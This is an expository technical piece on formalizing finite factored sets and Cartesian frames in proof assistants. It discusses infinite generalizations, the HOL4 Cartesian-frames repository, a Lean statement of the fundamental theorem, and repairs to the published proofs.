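The 2021 proofs use finiteness in two main places. Histories exist because there are only finitely many generating sets to intersect, and characteristic polynomials need finitely many terms with finitely many variables in each. Garrabrant writes that he assumed finiteness "fairly gratuitously" and expects many of the results to extend to infinite sets. A factored set can be infinite because a factor has infinitely many values or because there are infinitely many factors. These two cases differ greatly in how much they complicate the proofs.

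### A partition with no history

Let S be the set of infinite bit strings, with one factor for each position. Let T be the partition of S into strings with finitely many 1s and strings with infinitely many. (Garrabrant gives the same example in terms of finite and infinite sets of natural numbers.)

*T has no smallest generating set.*

*Proof.* A set C of factors generates T if strings that agree on C always lie in the same part of T. Suppose that C omits only finitely many positions. Two strings that agree on C then differ in finitely many places, so either both have finitely many 1s or neither does, and C generates T. Now suppose that C omits infinitely many positions. The string of all 0s agrees on C with the string that has 1s at exactly the omitted positions, but they lie in different parts of T, so C does not generate T. The generating sets are therefore exactly those that omit finitely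 many positions. Removing one more position from such a set gives a smaller generating set, so none is smallest. ∎

The intersection of any two generating sets generates T, as in the finite case. But the intersection of all of them is empty, and the empty set generates only the partition with one part. A proof assistant would still accept the definition of history as an intersection, but it would reject the lemma that the history generates its partition, which most of the theory depends on.

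### Finitely many factors with infinitely many values

A finite set of factors has finitely many subsets, so histories exist however many values each factor has. Garrabrant calls factored sets with finitely many factors finite-dimensional. He conjectures that the fundamental theorem holds for them, although his proof does not carry over directly.

The conjecture follows from the finite theorem if independence still means that P(x∩z) · P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z) · P(z) for all parts x, y and z. Orthogonality implies this equation by the same rectangle argument as before, which doesn't involve counting elements.

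For the converse, suppose that X and Y are not orthogonal given some part z, so that some factor b lies in both histories. Any set C of factors without b fails to generate X given z, so there are elements s and t of z for which χ_C(s, t) lies outside z or in a different part of X from s. We choose one such pair for each C and do the same for Y, which gives finitely many elements. For each factor, we keep only the values that these elements take, adding another value if only one is left. The combinations of the kept values form a finite factored set S′, which contains the chosen pairs and all their mixtures. No set of factors without b generates X or Y given z ∩ S′, so b is still in both histories. By the finite theorem, some factorizing distribution on S′ violates the equation. We extend this distribution to a factorizing distribution on S by giving every other element probability 0.

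This argument takes a paragraph and needs no measure theory, so a formalization could allow infinitely many values per factor at little extra cost.

If Z is continuous, however, the equation holds trivially, because every value of Z has probability 0 and both sides are 0 whatever X and Y are. The usual notion of conditional independence is stronger, since it compares how likely x and y are given the value that Z takes. Even the easy half of the theorem can fail under that notion.

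Suppose there are two factors, each consisting of a coin and a real number, with values written (c, u) and (d, v). Let Z be the following pair of real numbers.

| c | d | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (u, v) |
| 1 | 0 | (u − v, v) |
| 0 | 1 | (u, u + v) |
| 1 | 1 | ((u − v)/2, (u + v)/2) |

If Z = (p, q), then (c, u) is either (0, p) or (1, p + q), and (d, v) is either (0, q) or (1, q − p). All four combinations are possible, so they form a rectangle, and the two coins are orthogonal given every value of Z.

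Let the coins be fair, and let u and v be drawn independently from a normal distribution. Three of the rules preserve area, but the one in the last row halves it, which doubles the density of Z. As a result, the probability of (0, 0) times that of (1, 1), given Z, is always twice the probability of (0, 1) times that of (1, 0). Independence would make these products equal, so the coins are dependent given Z. The history of a coin given a value of Z depends only on which elements remain possible, and in the continuous case that isn't enough to determine whether the coins are independent given Z.

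### Infinitely many factors

With infinitely many factors, even the definition of a factorizing distribution has to change. In the finite theorem, a distribution factorizes when the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If the odd-numbered bits of an infinite string are fair coin flips and each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, every string has probability 0. A product of infinitely many halves is also 0, so the equation holds even though the bits are dependent. The definition should instead require every finite collection of factors to be independent, which makes the distribution a product measure.

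Garrabrant considers three definitions of orthogonality for this case:

- X and Y are orthogonal if some set of factors that generates X is disjoint from some set that generates Y.
- The history is the intersection of all generating sets, even if it does not itself generate the partition, and orthogonal partitions have disjoint histories.
- X and Y are orthogonal if they are orthogonal after merging the factors, in some way, into finitely many coarser ones.

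We can compare these definitions with probabilistic independence using the partition T, which separates strings with finitely many 1s from the rest. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, a string has finitely many 1s with probability 0 or 1 in any given product measure, so T is independent of itself in every product measure.

The other example, also from Garrabrant's paper, compares the questions "is every bit 0?" and "is every bit 1?". Let pₙ be the probability that bit n is 1. The bits are all 0 with positive probability only if pₙ tends to 0, and all 1 with positive probability only if pₙ tends to 1. At least one of the two events therefore has probability 0, so the questions are independent in every product measure, even though the answer to each depends on every bit.

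| | T and itself | "All 0s?" and "All 1s?" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every product measure | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal by disjoint generating sets | No | No |
| Orthogonal by intersected histories | Yes | No |
| Orthogonal after merging factors | No | No |

None of the definitions agrees with probability on both examples, and Garrabrant does not expect the fundamental theorem to extend to arbitrary factored sets. He is most optimistic about merging, because he conjectures that it can satisfy the five properties of conditional orthogonality and that the other two definitions cannot. He is interested in the infinite case partly because of physics. "Before" in a factored set needs no immediate predecessor, unlike the parent-to-child arrows in a causal graph, so it might suit continuous time.

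### Factored space models

The later version of the theory, by Garrabrant, Magdalena Wache, Sam Eisenstat, Matthias Mayer, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, uses the vocabulary of probability theory, but its main theorem is still about finite sets. In it, a factored space is a product Ω of finitely many finite sets. A factored space model adds a function from Ω to the possible observations, so that some factors can remain hidden.

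Structural independence in this setting is conditional orthogonality. The theorem again shows that, for any functions on Ω, it is equivalent to independence in every factorizing distribution. The definition of a factored set used here allows factors with only one value, unlike the 2021 definition. Such factors never appear in a history.

Mayer's argument with a straight line between two factorizing distributions requires the probability of an event to be a polynomial in λ, the fraction of the distance covered. If there are finitely many factors, it is a polynomial of degree at most the number of factors, even when the factors have infinitely many values. If there are infinitely many factors, it may not be a polynomial. Suppose the factors are infinitely many bits, and the path goes from the distribution that always gives all 0s to the one that always gives all 1s. At λ, each bit is independently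 1 with probability λ, so the probability of all 1s is 0 for every λ below 1 and 1 at λ = 1. This is not a polynomial, because a polynomial with infinitely many roots is 0 everywhere.

Other steps of the proof must change for infinite sets. One replaces the distributions of the irrelevant factors one at a time, so it works only if there are finitely many such factors. Another uses a distribution that gives every element of Ω positive probability, and no such distribution exists on an uncountable set.

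Garrabrant and colleagues present their theorem as generalizing the classical soundness and completeness theorem for d-separation from nodes to any functions of nodes. But their proof that the two criteria agree for nodes, in the factored space built from the graph, cites the classical theorem, so using that proof to derive the classical theorem would be circular. They remark that a direct proof is also possible. Deriving the classical theorem as a corollary in a proof assistant would require an argument that compares paths in the graph with histories.

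The same part of the paper wrongly claims a one-to-one correspondence between the distributions that factorize over the graph and those that factorize over the factored space. The claim fails when some events have probability 0. Suppose it never rains. The factor "wet if it rains" can then have any distribution without affecting what anyone observes, so many distributions on the factored space match the same distribution on the graph. The formula for the inverse divides by the probability of rain, which is 0. The comparison with d-separation needs only that every distribution on either side has at least one match on the other, which is true. A proof assistant would have forced a correction, even though everything here is finite.

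### Continuity in place of finiteness

In *Countably Factored Spaces*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's posts, the forum user Diffractor claims to extend the theory to compact metric spaces with countably many factors. Diffractor says that history, time and orthogonality stay well defined, with "no meaningful differences" from the finite case. Commenters on *countable factored spaces* noted that "countable" describes the number of factors rather than the size of the space, and asked for a self-contained definition.

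The claim cannot hold for all partitions, because T has no smallest generating set, but a continuous variable does have a history. Suppose X is continuous and C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ … are sets of factors that generate it, with intersection H. For any s and t, the elements χ_{Cₙ}(s, t) converge to χ_H(s, t), because each coordinate eventually stops changing. X has the same value at all of these elements as at s, so by continuity it also has that value at the limit. Therefore H generates X. If there are only countably many factors, the intersection of all generating sets is the intersection of such a sequence, so the history exists. The argument also works given a closed set E, since the limit stays in E.

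This excludes T, which is not continuous. The strings 1000…, 11000…, 111000… and so on have finitely many 1s, but they converge to the string of all 1s. "Is every bit 1?" is not continuous either, by the same sequence.

### The measure theory a formalization would need

The finite theorem needs only sums, but a general theorem about infinite sets would need three further pieces of probability theory.

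When the sets are infinite, the proofs need, among other things, a σ-algebra, the collection of subsets that have a probability. On an uncountable set, it usually can't contain every subset. For example, the axiom of choice yields a partition of the infinite bit strings into two parts such that changing any single bit moves a string to the other part. If the bits are fair coin flips, neither part has a probability. A theorem about "all partitions" would have to exclude this one, and many lemmas would also have to assume that their sets or functions are measurable.

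The formalization would also need product measures. With infinitely many factors, it would need a theorem, rather than just a definition, to show that some distribution on the whole product has the given distributions on the factors and makes them independent.

The hardest part is conditioning on events of probability 0. The conditional distribution given a continuous Z is unique only up to changes on a set of values with probability 0. Garrabrant's definition requires disjoint histories given every part of Z, but a probabilistic statement can apply only to almost every value. *A Theory of Structural Independence* adapts the definition by fixing a reference distribution and considering only distributions that give probability 0 to every event that has probability 0 under the reference distribution. It then requires the histories to be disjoint with probability 1.

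Existing libraries cover much of the general theory. Mathlib has σ-algebras, finite and infinite product measures, conditional expectation, conditional independence and Kolmogorov's zero–one law. It also has conditional distributions for variables with values in standard Borel spaces, which include the real numbers and the infinite bit strings. Isabelle's probability library also has infinite products and the zero–one law. Someone formalizing an infinite version would therefore mainly have to build the link between histories and conditional distributions. The finite definition cannot simply be copied for this, as the two-coin example shows.

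## The formalization of Cartesian frames in HOL

In 2021 DeepMind published a repository called *Cartesian Frames in HOL*, which contains machine-checked versions of results from Garrabrant's posts. It is the only known completed formalization of either framework. Ramana Kumar, whose counterexample led Garrabrant to withdraw a claim about sums, was formalizing the posts in HOL while he discussed them with Garrabrant in the comments.

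HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. The repository is written for HOL4, one of several proof assistants that use this logic. Definitions and theorems in HOL4 are grouped into theories, and each theory is written in a file whose name ends in `Script.sml`.

The repository follows the posts one by one, with theories numbered from zero. The theory `cf0` contains the general theorems of the first post, and `ex0` contains its examples. The first decomposition theorem for subagents comes from the ninth post, so it is in `cf8Script.sml`. This layout makes it easy to compare each post with its theory statement by statement. A person has to do this, because HOL4 can't check whether a formal statement is faithful to the post.

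The examples help with the same problem. For the two-row umbrella frame, the opening post lists the seven sets of worlds the agent can ensure and the two it can control. A proof assistant can confirm both lists by checking all 16 sets of worlds. A mistyped definition of "ensurable" would probably give a different list.

### Frames in simple type theory

HOL4's logic is a simple type theory. Every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and every type has at least one member. A type can't depend on a value, so there is no type "options of the frame C" that varies with C.

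The most direct way to represent a frame would be to let A and E be types. The dot is then a function that takes a member of each and returns a world. This works for the umbrella examples but not for the whole theory, because A and E may be empty and types may not. *cartesian frames definitions*, a reference list for the posts, gives five small frames that the theory uses throughout:

| Frame | Rows | Columns | Role |
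|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | One | Adding it to a frame with ⊕ changes nothing |
| ⊤ | One | None | Multiplying a frame by it with & changes nothing |
| 1 | One | One for each world | Combining it with a frame by ⊗ changes nothing |
| ⊥ | One for each world | One | Used to define subagents |
| null | None | None | Exception to several theorems |

Three of the five have an empty set of options. Many proofs also delete rows from a frame, and the remaining rows form a set but not, in general, a type of their own.

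The alternative is to choose large types once and let A and E be sets inside them. Kumar must have done something like this, because he wrote that he required the objects of a category to form a set, and all members of a set in HOL have the same type. Two frames in his category can have different options, but all the options must have the same type.

This choice complicates the use of functions, because a function in HOL is defined on a whole type. A function from A to B therefore also has meaningless values outside A, and two functions that agree on A but differ elsewhere count as different. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, who can each ring a bell, the tensor of their frames should have two columns, one for each morphism. If the options are natural numbers and the functions are unconstrained outside A, the tensor has infinitely many columns, all but two of them duplicates. The usual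 remedy is to require a fixed default value outside A. Every construction of a morphism then has to respect the default, and this has to be proved for the composition of two morphisms too.

Equality also needs more care than it gets in the posts. Under the tenth post, a reader remarked that all the isomorphisms in one section were actually equalities. For example, deleting columns from a frame and then transposing it gives the same triple as transposing first and then deleting rows. Garrabrant replied that he never considers equality of frames. The difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but equality is much more convenient in a proof assistant, because the user can replace a frame by an equal one inside any expression. Replacing it by an isomorphic one first requires a lemma that the surrounding construction respects isomorphism.

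### Too many frames

Kumar's main difficulty was that the category Chu(W) was too big for HOL to represent. It had to contain infinite frames and also, for any two frames, a frame whose agent options are the morphisms between them. Kumar asked Garrabrant whether the theory would lose much if it covered only finite frames, those with finitely many options for both the agent and the environment.

He also argued that some restriction is necessary in any logic. Suppose that all frames over W, of every size, formed a set. For each subset S of that set, there is a frame whose agent options are the members of S and whose environment is empty. Different subsets give different frames, so the set would have at least as many members as subsets, which Cantor's theorem rules out. Mathematicians working on paper avoid the problem by calling the collection of frames a class, which can be too large to be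 a set. Lean has an infinite hierarchy of ever larger types, so frames with options at one level form a type at the next level up.

Finite frames avoid the difficulty in HOL. Their options can be natural numbers, and there are only finitely many morphisms between two finite frames, so each morphism can be coded as a number. The frame built from the morphisms is then also a finite frame with numbers as options. However, proofs about tensors and subagents need extra steps for coding and decoding. If W is infinite, ⊥ is not a finite frame, because it has a row for every world. The definition of a subagent through ⊥ then refers to something outside the category, and a formalization would have to use an equivalent definition that doesn't mention ⊥.

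Garrabrant answered that he had mostly imagined finite cases and didn't think much would be lost. He could see a use for infinite frames if someone extended the theory to game theory, where an agent may choose among infinitely many mixed strategies (probability distributions over its options). Even then, he expected to need an assumption such as compactness to keep the infinite sets manageable.

The restriction makes the theorems weaker than the ones in the posts, few of which assume that anything is finite. It also means that whenever a theorem claims that some frame exists, the formal proof has to show that the frame is finite.

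### The decomposition theorem

The first decomposition theorem shows what happens to a statement on its way into HOL. In the ninth post, it reads roughly as follows: C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. A version in the style of HOL, with names chosen here for readability, would be

```
∀w c0 c1.
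  c0 ∈ frames w ∧ c1 ∈ frames w ⇒
  (subagent c0 c1 ⇔
   ∃c2. c2 ∈ frames w ∧
        mult_subagent c0 c2 ∧ add_subagent c2 c1)
```

The symbols ∀, ∃, ∧, ⇒ and ⇔ stand for "for all", "there exists", "and", "implies" and "if and only if". Most of this is a direct translation, except for the added condition that c0, c1 and c2 belong to `frames w`. On paper, calling something a Cartesian frame over W guarantees that a·e is a world in W. In HOL, a record of two sets and a function might not satisfy this, so the theorem has to assume it for c0 and c1, and the proof has to establish it for c2.

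This is easy for c2. The frame C₂ consists of some of the rows of C₁, so it is finite if C₁ is, its entries are still worlds in W, and its options need no new coding. This is harder for the frame Z that describes how C₀'s agent fits into C₁'s, because the columns of Z are the morphisms from C₀ to C₁.

The published proof is about ten lines long, and one line needs correcting. That line takes a frame Z with C₀ = C₁°(Z), but the definition only gives C₀ ≃ C₁°(Z). The argument still works with ≃, which its last step already uses. In a proof assistant, the proof would have to use ≃ from the start and would also need the lemma that ≃ is transitive.

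The proof relies on many equivalences, since the ninth post defines additive subagents in five ways and multiplicative subagents in six. The post begins with "sub-sums" and "sub-tensors", which are sums and tensors with some of their columns removed. The versions with a single function p, from which Garrabrant and colleagues start in their paper for philosophers, come third in both lists. The proof of the decomposition theorem uses the version with p for additive subagents and the version with Z for multiplicative ones. A formalization with only those two definitions could still prove the theorem without the other equivalences. However, it would no longer formalize the post, and it would lack some convenient tools, such as the definition by morphisms, which Garrabrant uses to prove that an additive subagent of an additive subagent is itself an additive subagent.

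### Corrections to the posts

Readers left more than a dozen corrections in the comments, mostly about missing symbols or wrong letters. The following corrections affected the mathematics.

| Post | As first published | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| First | In the proof that the union of two observable sets S and T is observable, the last step conditions on S again | It has to condition on T |
| First | An agent that can choose any of the four umbrella worlds can prevent only single worlds (and the empty set) | It can prevent any set that omits at least one world |
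| Fourth | A sum controls only what one of its two frames controls | False, by Kumar's counterexample |
| Ninth | A definition requires two morphisms to be equivalent | They have to be equal |
| Tenth | Deleting columns relates the old frame to the new one in a certain way | The relation holds in the other direction |
| Tenth | Externalizing V changes nothing if the agent's choice never affects V | The agent needs at least one option |
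| Eleventh | The definitions of observability through tensors apply to every frame | Frames with no rows need an exception |

It is unclear how many of these corrections the HOL work prompted, since the comments don't explain how the readers found the mistakes. The reader who reported the problem in the eleventh post later confirmed that the exception "works out", which sounds as if they had gone back to a formal proof. Anyone reading closely could have found the two mistakes in the first post.

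Two of the corrections involve empty sets of options, a case people tend to skip on paper. Externalizing V gives a frame in which each row picks one option from every group of the agent's options. If the agent has no options, there are no groups to pick from, so the new frame has exactly one row, the empty function. The old frame had no rows, so the two can't be isomorphic.

The problem in the eleventh post is similar. Let C be the frame with no rows and no columns, and let V have at least two parts. Every part of V is observable in C, because there are no options to combine. One of the definitions that use tensors then requires C to be equivalent to a tensor of frames that also have no rows. Each column of such a tensor is a pair of functions from the empty set. There is exactly one such pair, so the tensor has one column. An equivalence would need a function from that column to C's empty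 set of columns, and no such function exists.

The claim with the reversed relation in the tenth post has the one-word proof "Trivial", as does the false claim about sums. At least 19 claims in the tenth post have that proof.

Another proof in the tenth post still contains a slip. The post puts two options in the same group if they lead to the same part of V in every column. The proof needs this fact for two options a and a′, but the post states that a·e equals itself. It should state that a·e and a′·e lie in the same part of V, which gives the conclusion. Replacing the second a with a′ would not be enough, because the two options would then have to lead to the same world. If V is the weather, "umbrella" and "no umbrella" are in the same group, yet they lead to different worlds on a rainy day.

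### Upkeep

According to its README, *Cartesian Frames in HOL* is built against one particular commit (snapshot) of the HOL4 source code, and its proof scripts are fragile.

The fragility comes from the tactics in the scripts. One command might simplify the goal using all the library's facts about sets, leaving the rest to later commands. If a new version of the library simplifies an expression further, the next command may fail because the remaining goal is different. The system can also choose new names for variables that a later command refers to by name. Neither change casts doubt on the theorem, but the script stops with an error and someone has to fix it, often by changing a line or two. A development with many such scripts can need many of these repairs, and each requires someone who understands what the original author was trying to do at that point.

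With the exact HOL4 commit, a user can rebuild the 2021 proofs without these repairs, but first has to compile that old version of HOL4, which may need an old Standard ML compiler. Whether the scripts run on a current version of HOL4 is unknown, and trying them on one would be the quickest way to estimate how much work upkeep would take.

### How much one project can show about cost

The project shows that the theory of frames, including its category theory, can be formalized in a proof assistant with a fairly weak type system. The difficulties came from representation and degenerate cases rather than from deep mathematics. The posts were well suited to formalization because most of their longer proofs write out both functions of each morphism and check the required equation line by line, which is close to what a formal proof needs.

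The repository is much weaker evidence about labour, because it doesn't record the hours spent on the proofs. The posts began to appear in October 2020 and DeepMind published the repository in 2021, so if the first release was complete, the work took at most about fifteen months. That is compatible with a few weeks of spare time or a year of steady effort.

Kumar was also far from a typical user, since he had already used a proof assistant to verify the logic of proof assistants. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, which he wrote with Arthan and two others, gives a formal account of what statements in HOL mean. It also proves that the inference rules of HOL Light, a relative of HOL4, are sound, so that they never lead from true statements to a false one. Earlier work by John Harrison had covered all the rules except those for introducing new definitions, which Kumar and his co-authors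 added. They then implemented the kernel in the programming language CakeML and proved that the implementation follows the verified rules. Someone with this background already knows how to handle total functions, empty sets and coded objects in HOL. A newcomer would have to learn all of that, and probably couldn't ask the author of the theory which restrictions were harmless.

People publish the formalizations they finish and seldom publish the ones they abandon, so we can't tell from a single success how many attempts failed.

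In a much smaller public attempt, a reader of the opening post used Avalog, an experimental automated theorem prover, to encode the post's example of a Chu space in a short text file. The reader described the result as "still very basic" and suggested that Avalog might one day check some proofs about Cartesian frames. Encoding an example takes only a list of rows, columns and entries, without the work on morphisms and equivalence that the general theorems require.

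Little of the HOL development would carry over to finite factored sets. Both theories use partitions and functions, but every major library already has those. The proof of the fundamental theorem doesn't use the morphisms, tensors or biextensional equivalence that frames need, and it requires polynomials in several variables, which frames don't use. Someone working in Lean would also have to rewrite the HOL4 scripts, since Lean can't run them.

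## Stating and proving the fundamental theorem in a proof assistant

Searches of the web and arXiv in late 2026 found no public formalization of finite factored sets in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or HOL. The searches did not directly cover GitHub, Lean's Zulip chat or Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, so an unannounced project could exist. The top entries on the Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* index page in May 2026 were explanations, toy examples and follow-ups to the theory, including a reformulation by Mayer. A machine-checked proof of the fundamental theorem would probably have to start from the paper proof.

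The first task is to choose definitions. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) calls this the hardest part of formalization. It describes how several definitions in Mathlib reached their present form. Typically someone writes a definition, proves standard theorems about it, and rewrites it when the proofs become awkward.

### Two ways to define a factored set

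The literal design follows the 2021 paper and defines a factored set as a type S together with a set B of equivalence relations on S. Each equivalence relation represents a partition, relating two elements when they lie in the same part. Garrabrant proves that the main condition on B has an equivalent form that suits a proof assistant well. This form requires that, for every function g from B to S, there is exactly one s in S that lies in the same part of b as g(b) for every b in B. Lean's choice principle turns this into a function that takes each g to its s. When g has only two values, this function is the chimera function.

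B is a set inside the larger type of all equivalence relations on S, so a function on B must take a relation together with a proof that it belongs to B. Lean treats such pairs as members of a new type, called a subtype, and inserts conversions, called coercions, between the subtype and the original type. Gusakov and colleagues count subtypes and coercions among the main nuisances of formalization in Lean, and they warn that coercions get harder to manage as more layers are added.

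The other design is the indexed product. Let I be a finite type of coordinate names, and for each i in I let V i be the finite type of values that coordinate i can take. An element s of the product is a function that gives each i a value s i in V i. Lean has such functions built in, and two of them are equal if they agree at every i. In the literal design, the corresponding fact about factors is a lemma that the user has to prove and cite.

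Garrabrant and colleagues use this design and treat variables as functions on the product. A formalization could do the same, or keep partitions and represent them as equivalence relations. It's easy to translate between the two, since a function gives the relation "has the same value" and a relation gives the function that sends each element to its part. A function's codomain can include values that the variable never takes, but these only add cases in which both sides of the independence equation are 0.

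In an indexed product, the chimera function χ_C(s, t) is the function that equals s on C and t elsewhere. Mathlib calls it `C.piecewise s t`. The identity for intersections, on which the existence of histories depends, then has a proof along these lines:

```lean
example (C D : Set I) (s t : ∀ i, V i) :
    (C ∩ D).piecewise s t = C.piecewise (D.piecewise s t) t := by
  ext i
  by_cases hC : i ∈ C <;> by_cases hD : i ∈ D <;>
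    simp [Set.piecewise, hC, hD]
```

`ext i` reduces the equality of two functions to equality at an arbitrary coordinate i. The two uses of `by_cases` split on whether i is in C and whether it is in D, and `simp` selects the branch that applies in each of the four cases. The paper proves this identity and ten others together with the single word "Trivial". The other ten should need only small variations on the same script.

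Generation also corresponds to an existing Mathlib definition, `DependsOn`. `DependsOn f C` means that f s = f t whenever s and t agree on every coordinate in C. If f sends each element to its part under X, this is the earlier criterion for generation, so "C generates X" means that X depends only on the coordinates in C.

Conditioning on a subset E also requires deciding how to represent X|E. The 2021 paper treats X|E as a partition of E, which suggests a relation on the subtype of elements of E. But the proofs often move between sets such as z and x∩z, and each would have its own subtype. Gusakov and colleagues describe the same problem with matroids, structures that generalize linear independence. A matroid has a ground set, and mathematicians often delete elements from it. If the ground set were a type, each deletion would produce a new type and require coercions. Mathlib therefore keeps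 all the ground sets inside one fixed type, which requires some extra proofs about membership. For factored sets, the analogous choice is to leave X as a relation on the whole product and supply E as a separate argument.

### A statement in Lean

The following sketch uses the indexed product. It may need small changes to compile on a particular version of Lean.

```lean
import Mathlib
open scoped Classical

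variable {I : Type} [Fintype I] {V : I → Type} [∀ i, Fintype (V i)]
local notation "Ω" => (∀ i, V i)

def Generates (C : Set I) (E : Set Ω) (X : Setoid Ω) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ E, ∀ t ∈ E,
    C.piecewise s t ∈ E ∧ X.r (C.piecewise s t) s

def history (E : Set Ω) (X : Setoid Ω) : Set I :=
  {i | ∀ C, Generates C E X → i ∈ C}

def part (X : Setoid Ω) (x : Ω) : Set Ω := {t | X.r t x}

noncomputable def prob (p : ∀ i, V i → ℝ) (A : Set Ω) : ℝ :=
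  ∑ s : Ω, if s ∈ A then ∏ i, p i (s i) else 0

theorem fundamental (X Y Z : Setoid Ω) :
    (∀ z, Disjoint (history (part Z z) X) (history (part Z z) Y)) ↔
    ∀ p : ∀ i, V i → ℝ,
      (∀ i a, 0 ≤ p i a) → (∀ i, ∑ a, p i a = 1) →
      ∀ x y z,
        prob p (part X x ∩ part Z z) * prob p (part Y y ∩ part Z z) =
        prob p (part X x ∩ part Y y ∩ part Z z) * prob p (part Z z) := by
  sorry
```

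The first two lines load Mathlib and allow case splits on any statement, even one that no program can decide. The `variable` line introduces the finite type I and the finite types V i, and the next line makes Ω an abbreviation for the product of the V i.

`Generates` copies the definition of conditional generation, with its two requirements joined by ∧. `Setoid Ω` is Mathlib's type of equivalence relations on Ω, and `X.r a b` means that X relates a and b.

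`history` collects the coordinates that belong to every generating set. Someone still has to prove that these coordinates generate X.

`part X x` is the part of X that contains the element x. The theorem can therefore refer to parts by choosing elements, without having to mention an empty part.

In `prob`, the function p gives a number to each value of each coordinate. The product of these numbers is the weight of an element, and the sum over the elements of A is the weight of A. (`noncomputable` tells Lean not to generate a program for arithmetic with real numbers.)

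The first line after the theorem's name is conditional orthogonality, which requires X and Y to have disjoint histories given every part of Z. After the ↔, the theorem ranges over every p whose numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each coordinate, which gives exactly the product distributions. The last two lines are the equation for independence, and `sorry` marks the missing proof.

The statement does not assume that Ω is nonempty. If some V i is empty, there are no elements z, so orthogonality holds vacuously. There are no distributions either, because the numbers for that coordinate add up to 0 instead of 1, so the other side of the equivalence also holds vacuously.

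It would be easier to prove the theorem first for a single event E in place of `part Z z`, since the polynomial argument never requires comparing two parts of Z. The version for Z then follows by applying the result to each part. The version for events needs no exception when E is empty, because every set of coordinates, including the empty set, then generates X, and both sides of the equation are 0.

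### Back to the 2021 theorem

A formalization needs a second theorem connecting the two designs if it is also to verify the theorem in Garrabrant's paper. *Cartesian products*, part of a Lean companion to the textbook *Analysis I*, takes a similar approach. It generally follows the book's text even where a more idiomatic Lean solution exists, and it links its constructions to Mathlib's.

Given a factored set (S, B), let I be B, and let V b be the type of parts of b. The map from S to the product that sends each s to its list of parts is a bijection, by Garrabrant's definition of a factorization. It carries each partition of S to an equivalence relation on the product. It also carries mixtures to mixtures, because agreement on the factors determines a mixture in both settings. Generation, histories and orthogonality therefore correspond.

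Distributions need more care. If P factorizes over (S, B), let p b list the probabilities P gives to the parts of b. Then `prob p` agrees with P, which is enough to transfer the direction from orthogonality to independence. To transfer the converse, we start with an arbitrary p and build P from it. We must then show that P gives each part of b the probability listed in p b, because the 2021 definition refers to the probabilities of parts. This holds because, once the value at b is fixed, the sum over all other coordinates factors into sums that each equal 1.

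Converting products to factored sets is less straightforward. The 2021 definition excludes coordinates with only one value, so the conversion has to drop them. If some V i is empty, then Ω is empty and all coordinates give the same partition of it, the one with no parts. A product with three coordinates then becomes a factored set with one factor. However, deriving the 2021 theorem only requires the conversion from factored sets to products.

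### What Mathlib supplies

The proof depends on a mixture of general mathematics and facts specific to factored sets.

| Ingredient | Status in Mathlib | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence relations and partitions (`Setoid`) | Present | Translate Garrabrant's order, which runs the other way |
| Mixing two elements (`Set.piecewise`) | Present | A few identities |
| Dependence on a set of coordinates (`DependsOn`) | Partly present | The condition that mixtures stay in E |
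| Smallest generating set | Partly present | Closure under intersection |
| Unique factorization of polynomials in several variables (`MvPolynomial`) | Present | Nothing |
| Terms of a product of polynomials with no shared variable | Partly present | A lemma about coefficients |
| Equality of polynomials from their values (`MvPolynomial.funext`) | Partly present | The step from positive inputs to all inputs |
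| Finite product distributions | Partly present | An elementary version with sums |
| Characteristic polynomials, their divisors and blocks | Missing | Everything |

The table isn't tied to one release of Mathlib. Names and assumptions change, so a project should confirm each entry with Lean's `#check` command on the version it uses.

Lean can automatically infer that polynomials with real coefficients factor uniquely. The step from "irreducible" to "prime" then only requires citing an existing result, which is a strong reason to prefer Garrabrant's proof to Mayer's.

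`MvPolynomial.funext` shows that two polynomials are equal if they have the same value at every input, but the proof of the fundamental theorem only gives a polynomial q that vanishes at positive inputs. To show that q vanishes at all inputs, take any inputs f and add the same number t to each of them. The value of q at these shifted inputs is a polynomial in t. Since there are finitely many variables, the shifted inputs are all positive once t is large enough, so this polynomial has infinitely many roots. It is therefore 0 for every t, including t = 0, so q vanishes at f. A version of the library theorem for infinite sets of inputs would make this argument unnecessary.

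For distributions, the sum in `prob` is enough, so the proof doesn't need Mathlib's product measures. The indexed product also shortens the normalization step at the end of the converse. In the paper, Garrabrant divides Q_E(f) by Q_S(f) and then checks that the resulting distribution factorizes. With separate numbers for each coordinate, we can instead divide each coordinate's numbers by their sum, which gives a product distribution by construction. We need the longer calculation only for the second theorem, which is about sets of partitions.

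Lean has more than one notion of finiteness. Mathlib defines a finite set as a set whose elements form a finite type, and provides a function that turns such a set into a `Finset`, which one can sum over. Sets of coordinates are easiest to handle as ordinary sets, but the polynomials require sums, so the proof will need routine conversions between sets and `Finset`s. Summing over all of Ω and testing `s ∈ A` inside the sum, as `prob` does, avoids some of these conversions.

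### Repairs to the written proof

The basic properties of conditional generation, which make up Proposition 21 in Garrabrant's paper, need the most explicit repair. Their proof announces that the first four parts will use the equivalence in Proposition 20, but it leaves out the condition that mixtures stay in E. The earlier remark that this condition concerns only C and E repairs part 1, which passes from a partition to a coarser one. Part 3, that the set of all coordinates generates every X|E, goes back to the definition and is already complete. The other two parts need these arguments:

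- Part 2: If C generates both X|E and Y|E, it generates their common refinement. Either assumption supplies the condition about mixtures.
- Part 4: The empty set generates X|E exactly when X|E is indiscrete. For the "if" direction, mixing s and t by the empty set gives t, which is in E.

With the definition of `Generates` above, it's simpler not to use the equivalence at all. The definition contains both requirements, and each part follows by checking them for arbitrary s and t. For part 1, if `h` is the assumption that C generates Y and `hYX` is the assumption that Y is finer than X, the whole proof is roughly

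```lean
fun s hs t ht => ⟨(h s hs t ht).1, hYX (h s hs t ht).2⟩
```

The first component reuses the fact that the mixture stays in E. The second turns a relation under Y into a relation under X.

Several smaller slips also lie on the path to the theorem.

| Place in the paper | As written | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of X\|E | Uses the part containing e for every e in E, although E may have elements outside S | Let e range over the elements of E that are in S |
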